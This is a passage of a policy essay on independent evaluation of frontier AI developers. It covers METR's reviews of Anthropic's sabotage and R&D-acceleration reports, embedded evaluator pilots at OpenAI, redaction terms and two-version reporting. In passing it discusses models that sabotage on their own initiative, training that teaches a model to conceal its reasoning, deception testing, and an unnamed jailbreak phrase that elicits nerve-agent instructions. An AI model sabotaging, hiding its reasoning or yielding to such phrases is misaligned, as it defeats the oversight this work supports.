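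By these four tests, a regulator with legal powers is the most independent examiner. In Illinois, statute sets the scope of the auditor's work, but the developer pays the auditor. Invited evaluators vary considerably, and readers can't tell from the term "independent evaluator" which of the tests an evaluator passes.

### A reviewer who reads both versions

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that help cause a later catastrophe. The company gave METR the full text and the redacted version it planned to publish, and asked for public comments on the argument and the redactions.

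METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. It considered what kinds of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether Anthropic had weighed its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction was relevant to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filters its training data. Anthropic had marked each one in the text, which assured readers that the rest was intact.

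Only two kinds of redacted information mattered to METR's assessment: an estimate of the growth in effective computing power behind Opus 4, and some differences between the two models. After METR recommended a summary, Anthropic's public report mentioned that METR had received this information.

Anthropic also revised parts of the report because of METR's questions. It had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out its real reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

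The arrangement had weaknesses. METR had to submit its review to Anthropic before publication, and only an "informal understanding" limited Anthropic's checks to preventing leaks. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR writes that the process did not affect its conclusions or tone. But an earlier draft listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 and 9. Much of the difference came from Anthropic's improvements to its own report, and readers of the final version cannot see the original problems.

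METR dealt with this better when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating research. METR published both its original and its updated review, and recommended the original. It found that the report's evidence was too weak to establish its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill can therefore publish an unflattering review, at least when it agrees with the developer's conclusion.

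In its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote its own assessment instead of commenting on a company's. METR needed approval from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to release non-public facts, but the companies had no editorial control. This arrangement separates the power to redact facts from the power to block publication more clearly than a general right of approval does. A company could still withhold the facts that would persuade a reader to accept METR's conclusion.

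### The September promises

Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that evaluators work inside AI companies and be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. OpenAI also said assessors should have "editorial independence".

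On 18 September, more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set conditions for such arrangements in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations. The letter has five conditions:

- **Independence:** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No leading AI company owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and no payment depends on their findings.
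- **Variety:** Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and they may say publicly where they disagree with one another or with staff.
- **Transparency:** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- **Protection:** Companies do not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that will survive them.
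- **Access:** Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The letter accepts redactions only through a time-limited process and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. It doesn't settle who decides whether a detail qualifies, which is a serious gap because a developer could describe most of what an embedded evaluator learns as intellectual property.

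### What Reuters found

On 13 October, Reuters reported that the companies had been less generous in private negotiations than in their promises. Two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They had discussed having employees observe evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A third person said that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

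According to Stan's summary of the Reuters story, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that new evaluators had to let it review and approve their reports until they understood its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said that it usually removed secret details and that evaluators were free to mention any large cuts.

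The story relies on anonymous sources and describes talks that were still changing, so it is weak evidence about the final contracts. Anthropic's reply is more revealing. A new evaluator may well make more factual mistakes and be worse at recognising secrets, but the powers to correct and redact are enough to handle both.

OpenAI's reply describes a real improvement on the contracts it published in 2025, provided that its newer contracts match it.

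### What evaluators have agreed to since

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run.

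Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the clearest published terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the people who take part. Transluce has editorial control, except that OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

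Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company avoid confirming statements that are true but embarrassing. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

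Critics have objected more to the limits on access than to the publication terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

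Apollo considers the access too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, accused OpenAI of reducing the pilot to "one part of one model's training". His complaint is some evidence that Apollo can exercise its right to describe the pilot's limits in practice.

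The table compares the publication terms of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the developer can do to the text | What the examiner can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Refuse to approve it | Perhaps nothing about the terms without permission |
| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depend on it |
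| Apollo at OpenAI | Request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions; any refusal to confirm employees' statements |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Request redactions; bar results about internal-only models | What access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and the effect on the conclusions |

### How closeness weakens independence

Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that embedded evaluation borrows the idea of resident inspectors from American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for a government agency, whereas an embedded AI evaluator needs the company's permission to stay.

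An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften a finding, even if nobody at the company asks. Evaluators may also want jobs at the companies they examine, which usually pay better. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, on these grounds. It argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

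Some evaluators do have ties to AI companies. Page Hedley, who signed the open letter as the head of Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Such ties could give evaluators a motive to be lenient, but they don't show that any evaluator has been. They can also help an audit, because former employees know which records to ask for.

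An examiner with closer access to a system can learn more about it but may be less free to publish. Someone who tests a public chatbot from an ordinary account can usually publish every answer without permission. Once the same person has signed a confidentiality agreement and read the developer's training plans, the developer can argue that any later criticism draws on confidential material.

The proposed ban on working at two companies at once would protect secrets, but would also make each evaluator dependent on a single host and unable to compare it with others. A waiting period before the evaluator's staff move to a rival company would do less damage. Setting the length of the work in advance and sending different people next time also helps.

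Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests another protection, which is to test specific safety claims and report the results publicly. An evaluator who gets on well with the staff might describe a refusal rate as "strong overall", but would find it much harder to be lenient if the claimed rate were 99.9% and the measured rate were 99.7%.

### One report in two versions

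One way to settle the conflict over redactions is to write a full report for the regulator and a redacted one for the public. The regulator can act on the full evidence but must keep it secret. The public learns the conclusions and knows that the regulator can check whether the redactions are honest. The developer then has less reason to contest the examiner's access, because confidential details can inform the findings without reaching competitors.

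The examiner should send the full version, with a hash, directly to the regulator when the developer receives its draft. Otherwise, the developer could negotiate changes before any official sees the original. Each redaction should have the same number in both versions so that an official can look it up quickly.

Few arrangements today give a regulator the auditor's complete findings. In Illinois, officials receive the same redacted report as the public. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can press the company to fix a problem, but it is part of the organisation under examination, so it cannot replace a regulator.

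#### When the secret is the finding

Some findings are hard to separate from the confidential information behind them. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

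METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers, which is a serious reason because a method that speeds up AI research could be dangerous in a rival's hands as well as valuable. But the same evidence bears on whether Anthropic is safe. In its companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

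METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot weigh that evidence for themselves. This limitation matters more than usual because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. A second expert with the full report might reach a different conclusion.

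A regulator with the full version could appoint that second expert. The public version should then give the result and its importance but leave out the method. If an auditor finds a phrase that makes the refusal assistant explain how to produce a nerve agent, the report can state that such a phrase exists, how often it works and whether the developer has fixed the flaw, without revealing the phrase. In a few cases, even the result may help a competitor by showing that a method works. The regulator should then decide whether to withhold the result and for how long, because the developer has too much to gain from withholding it.

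#### When nobody reads the full version

The two-part report works badly if the regulator lacks the staff to read it. Developers could then justify heavy redactions by pointing to an official who has the full text but has not read it. The public would be worse off than with one moderately redacted report.

Checking a sample takes much less work than reading everything. Suppose a report has 200 redactions, and 10 of them hide something embarrassing that is not a secret. An official who checks 30 at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 10, and can check the rest if that happens. The examiner can also give the regulator a confidential list of the redactions that affected the conclusions, short enough for even a small office to read.

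If the regulator has no competent staff, or the government prefers secrecy, the examiner's public comments may be the only check on the redactions. Semafor reports that organisations from the left and right have asked the Trump administration to release its AI security framework, which it has declined to make public. Giving officials a full version therefore does not justify removing more from the public one.

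### The least a public version should state

A public report should include five statements, even if the developer removes other material. The right-hand column gives an example of each for the refusal audit.

| Statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | "We tested a claim about nerve-agent requests in English. We did not test long conversations. The developer paid for the audit." |
| Access given | "We read all 3,000 answers and the list of runs, checked the live filter settings and interviewed six employees." |
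| Access refused | "The developer declined to let us fine-tune a copy of the model or read messages between its safety team and its lawyers." |
| Kinds of redaction | "The developer removed eleven filter settings, two customers' names and one passage of chemistry. We have marked each place." |
| The examiner's view of the redactions | "Twelve are justified. Two conceal old filter settings that are no longer sensitive. None affects our conclusion." |

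The statement about refused access helps readers most when it is specific. If readers know that the auditor was not allowed to fine-tune the model, for example, they can see that the auditor could easily have missed a hidden ability. If a precise description would reveal a secret, the auditor can name a general category in public and give the regulator the details.

The developer may correct a factual error in these statements but should have no power to remove them. An examiner should get this in writing before the work begins, and turn the work down if the developer refuses, because the examiner will have much less room to negotiate after signing a confidentiality agreement.
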